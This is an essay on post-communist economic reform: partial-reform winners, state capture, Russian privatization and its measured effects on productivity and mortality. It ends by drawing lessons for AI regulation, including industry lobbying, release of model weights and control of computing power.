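Gaidar planned to free energy prices early in 1992, but the managers objected that Russian industry would collapse if it had to pay world prices, and the communists supported them. Viktor Chernomyrdin, who led the energy lobby, replaced Gaidar's energy minister in May and Gaidar himself in December. The managers wanted both free exports and a controlled domestic price, not a return to central planning, under which the state would have kept the export earnings.

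Cheap credit worked in a similar way. In 1992 the central bank lent at 10 or 25 percent a year while prices rose by 2,500 percent. A firm that borrowed 100 roubles at 25 percent had to repay 125 when prices were 26 times as high, so its repayment was worth less than 5 roubles at the prices when it borrowed. These credits to enterprises equaled 23 percent of GDP.

The winners could also block newcomers. In January 1992, President Boris Yeltsin decreed that anyone could trade anything anywhere, and tens of thousands of people began selling goods in the streets. The established traders complained to the mayors of the big cities. Moscow's mayor banned the street trade in April, and in May 1993 a new law required licences for almost every kind of business.

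In *Political Economy of Stalled Reforms*, Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee (2000) found that the winners' attitude to each main component of reform depended on how it would affect their privileges. By 1995 the big Russian business groups had come to support low inflation, partly because they now owned banks that earned high interest by lending to the government. They also liked privatization, since they had the money and connections to buy state firms cheaply. But they still opposed open competition and even-handed courts. They could accept a stronger central bank, though not necessarily one that supervised their own banks.

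Hellman acknowledged that a strong state might avoid the problem by keeping the free and controlled parts of the economy apart, as China's was often said to have done.

### What Hellman's figures show

Hellman tested the argument on 19 countries, leaving out six that had been through wars. He sorted them into four groups by how far they had freed prices, trade and the entry of private firms. The J-curve implied that reform did more economic damage the further it went, so the countries that had reformed most should have had the deepest recessions. If Hellman was right, output should have fallen most, and inequality risen most, in the middle groups.

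| Group | Countries | Fall in GDP by 1994 | Rise in Gini coefficient | Unevenness of reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Poland, Slovenia, Hungary, Czech Republic, Slovakia | 19.4% | 18% | 0.27 |
| High intermediate | Estonia, Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Albania, Romania | 35.2% | 43% | 0.74 |
| Low intermediate | Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Moldova, Kazakhstan | 43% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Slow | Turkmenistan, Ukraine, Uzbekistan, Belarus | 28.3% | 30% | 0.17 |

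The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has it all. The last column is based on scores that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), set up by Western and Eastern governments to finance the transition, gave each country in nine areas of reform. Hellman used the variance of those scores, which is high when a country has, say, free prices but no competition policy. The 19.4 percent for the advanced group comes from his text, but the country figures in his table average 17.4 percent, which makes his case slightly stronger.

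The pattern was what he expected. The extreme case was Russia, where the Gini coefficient doubled from 24 to 48 and the richest fifth's share of all income rose by 20 percentage points.

Hellman also found that countries with more political rights had reformed further (a correlation of 0.78), as had those with broader coalition governments (0.72). He therefore argued that a country should give the losers more say, because they have the most reason to hold the winners in check. This reversed the usual advice, which was to shield the government from the losers.

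Hellman wrote that these figures "cannot support any causal claims". Countries within each group also varied widely. Uzbekistan, a slow reformer, kept 89 percent of its GDP, one point more than Poland. Albania had the most uneven reforms of all, but lost only 26 percent. Across all 19 countries, the correlation between unevenness and the share of GDP that a country kept is about −0.34, which is in the direction Hellman expected but could easily be chance with so few countries. Russia also accounts for much of its group's average rise in inequality, which is 53 percent with Russia and 37 percent without it.

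Ukraine is the most awkward case. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee cite it alongside Russia as a country where insiders bought raw materials cheaply and sold them at world prices, and its economy shrank by 44 percent. But in Hellman's data it was among the countries that had hardly begun to reform, with scores as even as Slovakia's. Evidently, insiders could get rich from a decaying planned economy without much reform.

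### A second test

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the two theories against each other using yearly data on 25 countries from 1989 to 1999. He controlled for wars, foreign investment, trade with the European Union and how rich each country had been in 1987. Governments that answered to voters should have done worse at reform if losers were the main threat to it, and better if winners were. If losers were the main threat, high unemployment should also have made things worse still.

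Democracies did better than authoritarian states in Slantchev's estimates. For a typical country with 10 percent unemployment, the estimates imply inflation of about 55 percent in a democracy and over 110 percent in an authoritarian state. Income per person would be about 24 percent below its 1987 level in the democracy and 32 percent below in the authoritarian state. Unemployment did not seem to endanger reform either. In a democracy, the predicted fall in income was 28 percent when unemployment was 4 percent, and 20 percent when unemployment was 20 percent.

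In one result that fit the J-curve, governments that lasted longer had lower inflation and smaller falls in income, but the effect was weak in democracies, where it should have been strongest.

This is better evidence against the J-curve than for Hellman's alternative. Slantchev thought it close to impossible to measure the winners' influence, so he never observed them blocking reform. He also had no yearly measure of reform for the whole period, so he used inflation and income. Inflation is a poor substitute because by 1995 the Russian winners supported low inflation while still opposing competition and independent courts. A country they controlled could therefore score well on inflation. The unemployment result is also hard to interpret, since a government that stops subsidizing failing factories will have both more unemployment and more reform.

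### State capture

A few years before Slantchev's test, Hellman of the EBRD and Daniel Kaufmann of the World Bank tried to measure firms' influence over governments directly. They used the term "state capture" for firms' efforts to shape laws, policies and regulations to their own advantage by giving officials illicit private benefits. Bribing members of parliament to change a rule is state capture, while bribing an inspector to overlook a broken rule is what they call administrative corruption.

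Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* describes a late-1999 survey of the managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Most national samples had 125 to 150 firms, but those in Poland, Ukraine and Russia were larger. The interviewers asked whether private payments to influence parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly affected the firm. They also identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

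Hellman and Kaufmann summarized the results in *State Capture in Transition*, written for a South African commission of inquiry. In countries where capture was common, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become safer. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast there as in low-capture countries. The high-capture countries had made some progress in freeing prices and privatizing, but much less in building the institutions that markets need, as we would expect from Hellman's earlier argument.

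The link between bribery and success probably isn't explained entirely by growing firms being able to afford larger bribes. Successful firms in low-capture countries could have afforded bribes too, yet captor firms there had few advantages. A more serious limitation is that the survey relies on managers to report bribery, and they may have been franker in some countries than in others.

The survey also suggests that some of the firms bribing politicians were newcomers trying to get around old firms' advantages, rather than early winners protecting their gains. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day* reports that large old firms with formal ties to the state tended to inherit their influence and did not need to pay for it. New firms turned to bribery to compete with them, buying the secure property rights that the state failed to provide for everyone. Punishing bribery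 without improving the courts could therefore leave the old firms even stronger.

### How long the winners held on

Several of Russia's largest rents disappeared within about three years, although the word "equilibrium" implies that the halfway state will last. The government ended subsidized credits by decree in September 1993, and according to Åslund hardly anyone asked for them back. By 1995 export rents had fallen to a few percent of GDP. That year the government cut subsidies to enterprises by 7.1 percent of GDP, and inflation fell to 11 percent in 1997.

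Åslund thinks the rents shrank partly on their own. People learned not to hold roubles, so the central bank could extract less from them by printing money, and domestic prices gradually moved closer to world prices. As the rents shrank, the people who lived on them lost political power. Åslund also reports another explanation, suggested by Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman, that the reformers bought the bankers off with very high-yield government bonds. These gave the banks a new rent that depended on low inflation, so they no longer needed the old one.

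The two accounts are compatible, and neither implies that reform stops permanently. But the insiders regained their influence after 1996 and blocked further reforms until the financial crash of August 1998. Åslund, who had favoured fast reform from the start, blames the partial reforms for the crash.

Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee considered how such a blockage might end. Winners may come to want honest courts once they have property to protect, as some American "robber barons" did in the late nineteenth century. Otherwise the pressure has to come from small businesses, foreign competitors, lenders or a determined government. Their best example was Bulgaria, where powerful business groups had captured policy more thoroughly than in any other post-communist country outside the former Soviet Union, or in the Baltic states. After a crisis in 1996, voters elected a reformist government that quickly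 stabilized the economy and seemed to make those groups obey the rules.

### Did the fast reformers do better?

One of the main arguments for fast reform was that partial reforms create groups that defend them, so a government should spend as little time in them as possible. Supporters of this argument also claim that the results support it.

Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy reviewed about 25 years of data in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for free markets and so had an interest in the answer. Havrylyshyn had earlier worked at the IMF, which made its loans to many of these governments conditional on reform. They count a country as a rapid reformer if its EBRD score rose by at least one point, on a scale from 1 to 4.3, in the first three or four years. They also include Croatia, Slovenia and the Baltic states, which caught up a little later.

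By most measures the rapid reformers did better, with higher incomes, smaller increases in inequality and much less poverty. In the former Soviet countries outside the Baltics, the share of people living on less than $2 a day peaked at over 40 percent, while in Central Europe and the Baltics it stayed very low.

The paper also answers the advice to build institutions before freeing markets. No post-communist country did this, and those that delayed liberalization did not build institutions any faster. The rapid reformers ended up with better ones, although even their institutions lagged behind their liberalization. In 2010 the Baltic states scored the maximum of 4.3 for liberalization but only 3.54 for institutions.

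Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy agree with Hellman that delay helped the oligarchs. They note that the gradual reformers of the former Soviet Union had 0.485 billionaires per million people, compared with 0.255 in Central and Eastern Europe and 0.11 in the Baltics. This is weak evidence, because the Baltic figure amounts to about one person, and Russia has much more oil and metal to get rich from. The three authors are puzzled that Belarus, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which reformed least, did slightly better economically than the gradual reformers. Hellman would be less surprised, since the slow reformers in his study also lost less than those in the middle.

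The main objection is that the two groups started under different conditions. Popov, in *The holy trinity of transition*, accepts that countries which liberalized more had smaller recessions, but finds that this mostly reflects the difference between Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Within each region, the link is much weaker. The Soviet republics had more arms factories, larger and less adaptable enterprises, and trade routes that made sense only inside a single planned economy, so more of their output turned out to be unprofitable when governments freed prices. Popov also blames the collapse of state institutions and poor management of budgets and inflation.

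An invented example shows how far such differences can mislead. Suppose ten western countries each lose 20 percent of GDP and ten eastern ones each lose 50 percent, regardless of how fast they reform. Eight of the western countries reform fast, but only two of the eastern ones do. The ten fast reformers lose 26 percent on average and the ten slow ones 44 percent. Anyone who compared only these averages would conclude that fast reform had saved 18 percent of GDP.

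Popov's own explanation is open to dispute as well. He thinks that early democratization did serious harm in countries with a weak rule of law, because their governments lost the ability to enforce contracts. Slantchev found that democracies did better. But most of the successful democracies were in Central Europe and the Baltics, so the regional difference may affect his result too. These countries also had a realistic prospect of joining the EU, which rewarded reform and discouraged reversing it.

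Supporters of speed reply that some countries reformed quickly despite a bad start. Åslund names the Baltic states, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, and notes that the last two grew by 11 and 10 percent in 1997. The Baltic states are the strongest examples, because they had been part of the Soviet Union and still overtook most of the other Soviet republics, though they too had the prospect of EU membership. Georgia's growth is less impressive because its registered GDP had fallen by 77 percent between 1989 and 1994, according to Åslund's own figures in another paper. Growth of 11 percent therefore restored only two or three percent of its 1989 output.

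It is also hard to decide which countries reformed quickly. Hellman describes Hungary's strategy as explicitly gradual, while Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy count the country as a rapid reformer. They put Russia in a category of its own, the "aborted big bang", because opponents removed Gaidar within a year and reversed some of his reforms. That description is fair, and Popov likewise says that Russia freed prices and privatized quickly without controlling inflation or subsidies. But if a fast programme that collapses no longer counts as fast, the fast group will contain mostly successes, and its record will understate the risk of failure that a government faced when choosing a strategy in 1991.

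The output figures are uncertain too. Communist statistics overstated production, and later ones missed much of the underground economy, which was large in Russia and Ukraine. If half-reforms and heavy licensing drove businesses underground, the official figures exaggerate the partial reformers' losses most. Inequality statistics probably understate inequality, because rich people are better at hiding their income. The reform scores are partly judgements by economists who could see how each economy was doing when they scored it.

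We therefore can't conclude from the comparison that Ukraine would have matched Poland's results if it had reformed as quickly. But the comparison is evidence against two claims made confidently in the early 1990s: that the deepest reforms would cause the deepest recessions, and that governments that delayed reform would use the time to build better institutions.

### What to expect from AI companies

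An AI company would be a winner in Hellman's sense if it did better under partial rules than under either no rules or complete ones. This could easily happen. Suppose a law requires developers to publish a safety plan, but nobody has the job of checking whether they follow it. A large developer can show the plan to cautious customers as evidence that it obeys the law, at very little cost, whereas an independent inspection might reveal that it doesn't follow the plan. Or suppose a law requires a licence that only companies with large legal departments can get quickly. Those companies gain from the requirement as long as no later rule makes it easier for smaller competitors to get a licence.

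The table gives three companies' yearly profits in arbitrary units.

| Company | No rules | First rule only | Complete regime | What it should lobby for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 90 | Keep the first rule and stop there |
| B | 100 | 95 | 85 | No rules, or repeal |
| C | 100 | 105 | 115 | The complete regime |

Only Company A behaves like the Russian oil managers. Company B dislikes regulation, and Company C makes more money when customers can trust the whole industry. A and B would both oppose the second rule, so we couldn't tell them apart by their opposition alone. We could ask them about the first rule, which A would defend and B would want repealed.

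If the 1990s are a guide, companies like A will probably support measures that make their market more predictable, such as a single set of definitions for a whole country. They will probably resist measures that expose them to outside inspection or make it easier for rivals to enter. The dispute in the United States over whether federal AI rules should override state ones is an obvious place to look for this behavior, because a weak federal rule could protect a company from stricter state rules.

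The prediction would gain support if the same companies backed a first rule, opposed its repeal and the next step, and fought hardest against the measures that threatened their advantages rather than those most expensive to comply with. It would gain further support if legislatures were more likely to take the next step where smaller firms, customers and people harmed by AI had more influence.

The prediction would be weaker if companies that had accepted the first rule later campaigned to repeal it, which would look more like the J-curve, or if most of them supported stronger rules that reduced their own advantages. A stalled law alone would not confirm the prediction, because legislators may stop when they do not know what to do next, and a company may oppose a bill because the bill is bad.

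Hellman's argument seems to favour a comprehensive early regime, because an incremental one needs a new decision from the legislature at every step, which gives the winners more chances to block it. But he warned that radical programmes were vulnerable too, because their parts took effect at different times. A comprehensive AI law that phases in its duties over several years would have the same weakness.

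Legislators can make blocking harder by writing the second step into the first law, so that the step takes effect unless they vote to stop it. An expiry date on the first rule would also give Company A a reason to accept a somewhat stricter replacement, because its profit would fall from 110 to 100 if the rule lapsed. A review date alone gives it no such reason, because the rule stays in force if the review leads to nothing.

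Waiting for the winners to weaken might not work as well for AI oversight as it did in Russia. The Russian exporters' rents shrank as domestic prices caught up with world prices, but an AI company's advantage from an incomplete rule could grow with the AI market.

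## Privatization before the supporting rules

The winners Hellman described blocked further reform because it would have ended their rents. The designers of Russian privatization hoped that new private owners would instead press the government for courts and company law, which they would need to protect their property. On this reasoning, the state could privatize its firms first and develop the supporting laws later.

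### The case for going first

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, made the argument while the programme was under way. They were involved in it, as Boycko worked at the Russian Privatization Center and the design drew on some of their earlier writing. They thought state firms were inefficient because the inefficiency suited politicians. A minister who fears unrest wants a factory to keep workers it doesn't need, and repays its managers with subsidies and cheap credit.

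Privatization makes this bargain more expensive. Suppose the unneeded workers cost a factory 1 million roubles a year. A manager who owns no shares loses nothing by keeping them, but one who owns a fifth of the factory loses 200,000 a year and will want at least that much in return. Boycko and colleagues also expected privatization to eliminate the ministries that gave firms their orders, and to create owners who would object to paying taxes to subsidize other firms.

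The three economists did not think privatization would be enough. Firms also needed competitors, shareholders who could put pressure on managers, and lenders who did not answer to politicians. They pointed out that many Polish state firms had begun to restructure without being sold, because they faced competition and stricter banks. But credit was looser in Russia, so politicians there still had plenty of money to influence managers. Politics already made privatization slow, and the economists thought that slowing it deliberately would stop it altogether. Free shares were also the one part of the reforms that ordinary people could clearly gain from.

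Shleifer and Vishny stated the claim about law most plainly in a 1998 book. They argued that new owners would lobby for the institutions that markets need, and that these institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around".

### Vouchers, 1992 to 1994

Russia had no privatization programme when Anatoly Chubais took over the state property committee in October 1991. Managers and employees effectively controlled the state firms, and their lobbies controlled parliament, so Chubais had to make concessions to get their consent. He also had to win over local governments, which got the right to sell most small shops and keep the money. In June 1992 President Yeltsin signed a decree that turned large and medium-sized state firms into joint-stock companies. The state held all the shares at first, and each firm's workforce then chose how much of the company it would take.

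| Option | What insiders could get | Firms choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers: 25 percent free, without votes. Top managers: 5 percent at a nominal price | 21.0% |
| 2 | Workers and managers: 51 percent, with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992 | 77.8% |
| 3 | Managers: up to 40 percent at very low prices, if they promised to avoid bankruptcy | 1.3% |

The price in the second option was above the July 1992 book value, but inflation was so high that this book value soon bore no relation to what the assets would sell for. Under the first two options, employees could also buy another 5 or 10 percent cheaply.

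The next portion of shares went to the public. Between October 1992 and January 1993, about 150 million Russians could each collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles from their savings bank for 25 roubles, or about 5 cents, and almost all of them did. They could sell the voucher or use it to bid for shares. In the usual kind of bid, they handed in the voucher and received as many shares as it could buy at the auction's clearing price.

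Eighteen firms went to auction in December 1992, and the total had reached 2,418 by the end of June 1993. The average auction sold only about a fifth of a firm's shares. The government's property funds often kept another fifth, and when they sold shares for promises of investment, the buyers were frequently the managers or their friends and relatives. By July 1994, 14,000 medium-sized and large enterprises, or 70 percent of Russian industry, had become joint-stock companies. Outside shareholders and workers each held such small stakes that managers stayed in charge of most firms.

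Boycko and colleagues calculated that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at only $5 billion to $10 billion, roughly the value of one large American company. ZIL, a Moscow truck maker with over 100,000 employees, was valued at $16 million. The second most valuable company was a Moscow hotel with 154 employees. The sample did not yet include the most valuable oil and gas companies, and many factories made goods that nobody would buy at market prices. But buyers may also have doubted that managers would ever share the profits with them.

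The programme therefore changed control of the firms less than it changed their ownership. It weakened the ministries but mostly confirmed the power of the managers who already ran the firms. Privatized firms still received subsidies for keeping people employed. Boycko and colleagues worried about how entrenched the insiders were but argued that forcing large outside shareholders on Russian managers, as the Czech programme did, would have made privatization politically impossible.

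### Loans for shares, 1995 to 1996

The second programme was much smaller but is much more notorious. By 1995 the government needed money before a presidential election that the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was widely expected to win. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatization that year but raised only about $36 million by September. Parliament had also banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed getting around the ban by having businessmen lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit.

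Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, reconstructed what happened. The original list had 43 companies, but most managers got theirs removed, and only 12 attracted bids. The loans came to about $780 million. The government never repaid them, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves. These were the largest stakes for which market prices are available, along with the small but valuable stake in LUKoil:

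| Company | Stake | Winner | Paid to the state | Market value, October 1995 | Market value, August–September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | $160m | $291m | $298m |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | $107m | $128m | $230m |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Vladimir Potanin | $230m | $264m | $321m |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | Its own managers | $41m | $383m | $340m |
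| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its own pension fund | $88m | $288m | $795m |

The organisers kept competition to a minimum. Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town on a day when the local airport was closed. Winning bids were often just above the starting price and came from companies that turned out to be fronts for the auctioneers. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show that he had offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars more than the winner.

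Treisman agrees that the sales looked corrupt but thinks critics exaggerate almost everything else about them. The stakes were worth only 8 to 10 percent of a very small stock market. At 1995 prices, the managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got discounts of $542 million, while the three famous "oligarchs" in the table got $185 million between them. He also compares the discounts with those in ten other emerging markets, where governments sold shares for about 34 percent less than their price after a day's trading.

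His defence of the prices is only partly convincing. The buyers took real risks, since Zyuganov might have cancelled the sales, and Western investors refused to join Khodorkovsky and Berezovsky when approached. But risk cannot explain a low price when the seller rejects higher bids. Three of the five discounts in the table exceeded 34 percent at 1995 prices, and four did at 1996 prices.

The government also had a legal way to undo the transfer, by repaying the loans and reselling the shares in open auctions. For the seven companies with known market prices in the late summer of 1996, it had borrowed about $606 million against shares worth about $2.06 billion. A quick sale of such large blocks would have brought in less than that, but the government could probably still have come out well ahead. By then Yeltsin had won the election, so fear of a Communist victory was no longer an obstacle.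 Treisman can only guess why nobody acted. Possible reasons are that Yeltsin was seriously ill, the deadline was two months away, and the government was reluctant to start a bruising fight with the owners the transfer had enriched.

### Why owners might not want good law

In *After the Big Bang*, Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) modelled the claim that new owners would demand good law. In the model, each owner of a privatized firm can either invest to build its value or strip its assets, selling what they can and moving the money somewhere safe. Owners who build value want the rule of law because they depend on contracts and need to keep what their investment earns. Asset strippers have little use for it, and it may hinder them. The more owners oppose the rule of law, the less likely the country is to get it.

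In their numerical example, building returns 1 if the rule of law arrives and ¼ if it doesn't. Owners differ in how much they could get by stripping, and the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share x of owners strip, the rule of law arrives with probability (1 − x)², so the expected return to building is

¼ + ¾(1 − x)².

If nobody strips, the rule of law is certain, building returns 1, and no owner can do better by stripping. But if owners come to expect that 10 percent of them will strip, the chance of the rule of law falls to 81 percent and the return to building falls to 0.86. The 14 percent of owners who can get more than that by stripping will then strip. That lowers the chance of the rule of law to 74 percent, and the share of owners who strip rises to 20 percent. The process stops when two-thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of the rule of law is one in nine.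 Owners then get about 0.56 on average, compared with the 1 they would each have had if everyone had built.

With other numbers, a country can settle at either a good or a bad outcome. Suppose there are 100 owners, building pays 100 under the rule of law and 25 without it, and the chance of getting the rule of law equals the share of owners who build. Thirty owners could get only 10 by stripping, so they always build. Twenty could get 110, so they always strip. The other 50 could get 60. If those 50 build, the rule of law has an 80 percent chance and building is worth 85 on average, which is more than they could get by stripping. If they strip, the chance is only 30 percent and building is worth 47.5, so stripping is the better choice. The owners and firms are the same in both cases, and only the owners' expectations of one another differ.

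In this example, if modest enforcement before the transfer cut the middle group's gain from stripping from 60 to 45, its members would build even if they expected one another to strip. But if being able to send the money abroad safely raised the gain to 90, they would strip even if they expected one another to build. Hoff and Stiglitz thought Russia made this mistake by opening its capital markets early, because people who stripped assets at home could keep the proceeds under the protection of foreign law. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15 billion to $20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001.

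The model shows only that the reformers' prediction could fail. In a 1999 survey, 73 percent of Russian firms did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights, compared with 25 percent in Poland. This gap is consistent with the model, but also with many other theories. Hoff and Stiglitz also suggest that countries rich in oil and minerals ended up with weaker rule of law because they had more assets to strip. Their table of 14 countries fits this loosely, but firms in Moldova, which relied least on such exports, were the most distrustful. They acknowledge that the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

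The history of Yukos partly supports the reformers. Its new owners used both fair and unfair means to squeeze out minority shareholders. They then wanted foreign investors, and the company became a leader in transparency and corporate governance. But the owners could reform their own company without securing reliable courts for everyone, and by 2005 the state had used tax claims to dismantle Yukos.

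Shleifer later revised his view of the debate. In *The New Comparative Economics*, he and four co-authors, including Djankov and Glaeser, wrote that in the early arguments "the emphasis on speed turned out to be excessive". They still associated a lack of reform with stagnation, but thought differences between countries had more to do with how well their new institutions worked.

### Did privatized firms become more productive?

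In *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006) followed manufacturing firms in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine that were originally state-owned. They measured multifactor productivity, which is how much a firm produces with a given amount of labour and capital. A closely similar dataset, which they used in *Employment and Wage Effects of Privatization* (2008), covers 30,000 firms, nearly all the manufacturers that the four countries inherited from central planning.

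The effect of privatization is hard to measure mainly because better firms are more likely to be privatized. In Russia, domestically owned private firms were about 14 percent more productive than state firms in the same industry and year. This advantage disappeared when Brown and colleagues compared each firm with its own past and accounted for how fast its productivity had already been growing.

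| Country | All privatized firms | Domestic owners | Foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| Hungary | 8% | 5% | 23% |
| Ukraine | 2% | 2% | 36% |
| Russia | −3% | −3% | 18% |

The figures are privatization's effects on productivity, relative to firms that stayed state-owned. The Ukrainian estimate for domestic owners is too small to distinguish from zero, and the Russian estimate for foreign owners is too imprecise to do so. The split by type of owner comes from *Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Gehlbach 2012), which reprinted the estimates and then extended the Russian data.

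In the longer data, Russian firms with domestic private owners were about 15 percent less productive between 1996 and 1998 than they would have been under state ownership. The gap had closed by 1999. A gain of about 10 percent appeared in 2003 and grew to about 30 percent in 2005, although the 2005 figure relies partly on estimates of firms' capital. Nearly all the firms had been privatized in 1993 and 1994, so the benefits took about nine years to appear, whereas in Hungary and Romania they appeared almost at once.

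Some of the early Russian loss might not have been real. Managers who sold output cheaply to their own trading companies would have made their firms look less productive than they were. Firms might also have hidden sales from the tax authorities. But a later survey suggested that privatized firms in Russia understated their revenue by only 3 percent more than state firms did, compared with 7 percent in Hungary.

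Results also varied widely within Russia, though the privatization programme was the same nationwide. Brown and colleagues found that privatization worked better in regions with more officials per person, where other surveys showed shorter queues for licences and smaller bribes. More officials may have meant better service, or more competition among those who took bribes. Either way, how a privatized firm fared depended partly on the local administration, which is some of the best evidence against the idea that private ownership could come first and the supporting rules would follow.

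Estrin and three co-authors reviewed the wider literature in *The Effects of Privatization and Ownership in Transition Economies* (2009). They found that privatization had mostly positive effects in Central Europe, with larger effects under foreign owners and in later years. In the former Soviet countries outside the Baltics, the effects under domestic owners were negative or insignificant. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2016), in *Where does privatization work*, used data on 70,000 firms in five countries and found average gains of about 5 to 12 percent in profitability, productivity and growth, though results again varied widely.

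Foreign owners probably helped partly because they brought money and skills, but they also tended to choose promising firms, and no statistical method fully corrects for that. The larger effect of foreign ownership therefore doesn't prove that Russia could have done as well by selling to foreigners, few of whom wanted to buy in 1995.

The loans-for-shares companies fall outside these estimates. Treisman reports that between 1999 and 2003 oil output rose by 62 percent at the companies the oligarchs had bought, 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, and 15 percent at three state-owned companies. This is strong evidence against the belief that the oligarchs kept looting their own companies, although it covers only eight firms. It does not answer the complaint that such owners discredited private property itself and captured politics. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and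 Rachinsky, 2005) records that complaint alongside the case for the oligarchs.

### The dispute over deaths

Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) blamed part of the rise in deaths across the region on fast privatization. The paper compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It counted a country as a mass privatizer if it had transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. Mass privatization was associated with a rise of about 13 percent in these men's mortality, and the paper named unemployment as one likely reason.

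John Earle and Scott Gehlbach, who also worked on the productivity estimates, replied in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They found that the association did not hold up when they recalculated the measure of privatization, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, or accounted for each country's existing mortality trend. They also did not find that Russian regions that privatized more in the early 1990s had larger increases in mortality.

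The unemployment explanation looks doubtful too. In their study of jobs and wages, Brown and colleagues found that privatization to domestic owners had almost no effect on employment in any of the four countries and cut wages only slightly. Privatization could still have harmed people in other ways, such as if new owners closed the clinics and housing services that Soviet factories had provided. But many other things changed in those years. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2013) attributed a large share of the Russian deaths to the end of the campaign, which had kept many heavy drinkers alive in the late 1980s.

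In *The Effect of Rapid Privatisation on Mortality in Mono-industrial Towns in Post-Soviet Russia*, Azarova and colleagues (2017) compared towns rather than whole countries. They matched ten towns whose main employer had privatized quickly with ten similar towns where it had privatized slowly, and interviewed nearly 14,000 people about the lives and deaths of some 38,000 relatives. After adjusting for drinking, smoking and social position, they found that mortality among working-age men was 13 percent higher in the fast-privatizing towns, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 26 percent.

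This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it relies on memories of events about twenty years earlier, and the towns may have differed in ways the matching didn't account for. We would also expect a botched privatization to do the most harm in a town with one employer. The study makes it plausible that fast privatization caused deaths in such towns, but we can't use it to estimate how many of Russia's deaths in the 1990s had this cause.

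### A narrow lesson about transfers

This evidence does not show that a government should always finish the rules before it gives up control. Hungary and Romania benefited from privatizing even though their laws were imperfect. Waiting also carried risks, because managers could strip assets from state firms too. In the 1990s, critics accused the managers of Gazprom, the gas company in which the Russian state kept a large stake, of diverting assets to companies they owned.

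The order matters most when the new owners can profit from conduct that a later law would forbid, and the government has no practical way to take the asset back. Before the transfer, the government can attach conditions to something they want. Afterwards, it has to impose those conditions on people who are richer and have more reason to resist. The Russian government had limited bargaining power from the start because managers already ran the firms day to day. It was in a stronger position in 1995, when outside bankers wanted shares they did not yet hold, but it was also short of money.

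### Model weights and computing power

The closest AI counterpart is the release of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, including by training away its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. After that, neither Meta nor a government could have collected all the copies.

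In Dewatripont and Roland's model, releasing a model's weights amounts to a reversal cost with no upper limit, so information is most valuable before the release. A legislature can later punish harmful uses or regulate the companies that host a model, but it can't make everyone with a copy install a correction. Incident reports will come too late for the released model, though they will help with the next one. If a government wants tests for dangerous abilities, it needs to require them before the weights are public.

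A released model differs from a privatized oil company because one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else. Vouchers were supposed to spread ownership but left control with managers. Releasing weights does spread control, because it lets outside researchers study a model and makes users less dependent on a few companies. If developers keep their weights private, control stays concentrated, and that concentration might also become hard to undo.

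The reason for worry also differs. In Hoff and Stiglitz's economic model, the outcome depends on how many owners support good law. Once an AI model's weights are released, even if 99 percent of users supported strict rules, the other 1 percent would still have the AI model.

Control over computing power looks more like loans for shares. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford, and governments want what those companies produce. But most of these companies bought their chips on the market, whereas the Russian bankers acquired companies that the state already owned. Data centres are also large and fixed in place, so governments can find, inspect and tax them, and can use the law to reverse this kind of concentration far more easily than they can recall a released file.

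It is less clear whether a government would use that power. If it relied on a few companies for its own computing, or for much of its economic growth, it might behave like the Russian government of 1996, which had the right to reclaim its shares but let the deadline pass.

A data centre owner has more reason than a Russian oil trader to want predictable law, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and can't be moved abroad quickly. But owners who want secure contracts may still oppose safety rules that mostly benefit other people. Governments have the best chance of obtaining such rules while a company still needs something from them, such as land, electricity or a subsidy. For example, they could refuse to connect a data centre to the grid unless its owner agrees to allow inspections.

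## A regulator before the market: Poland and the Czech Republic

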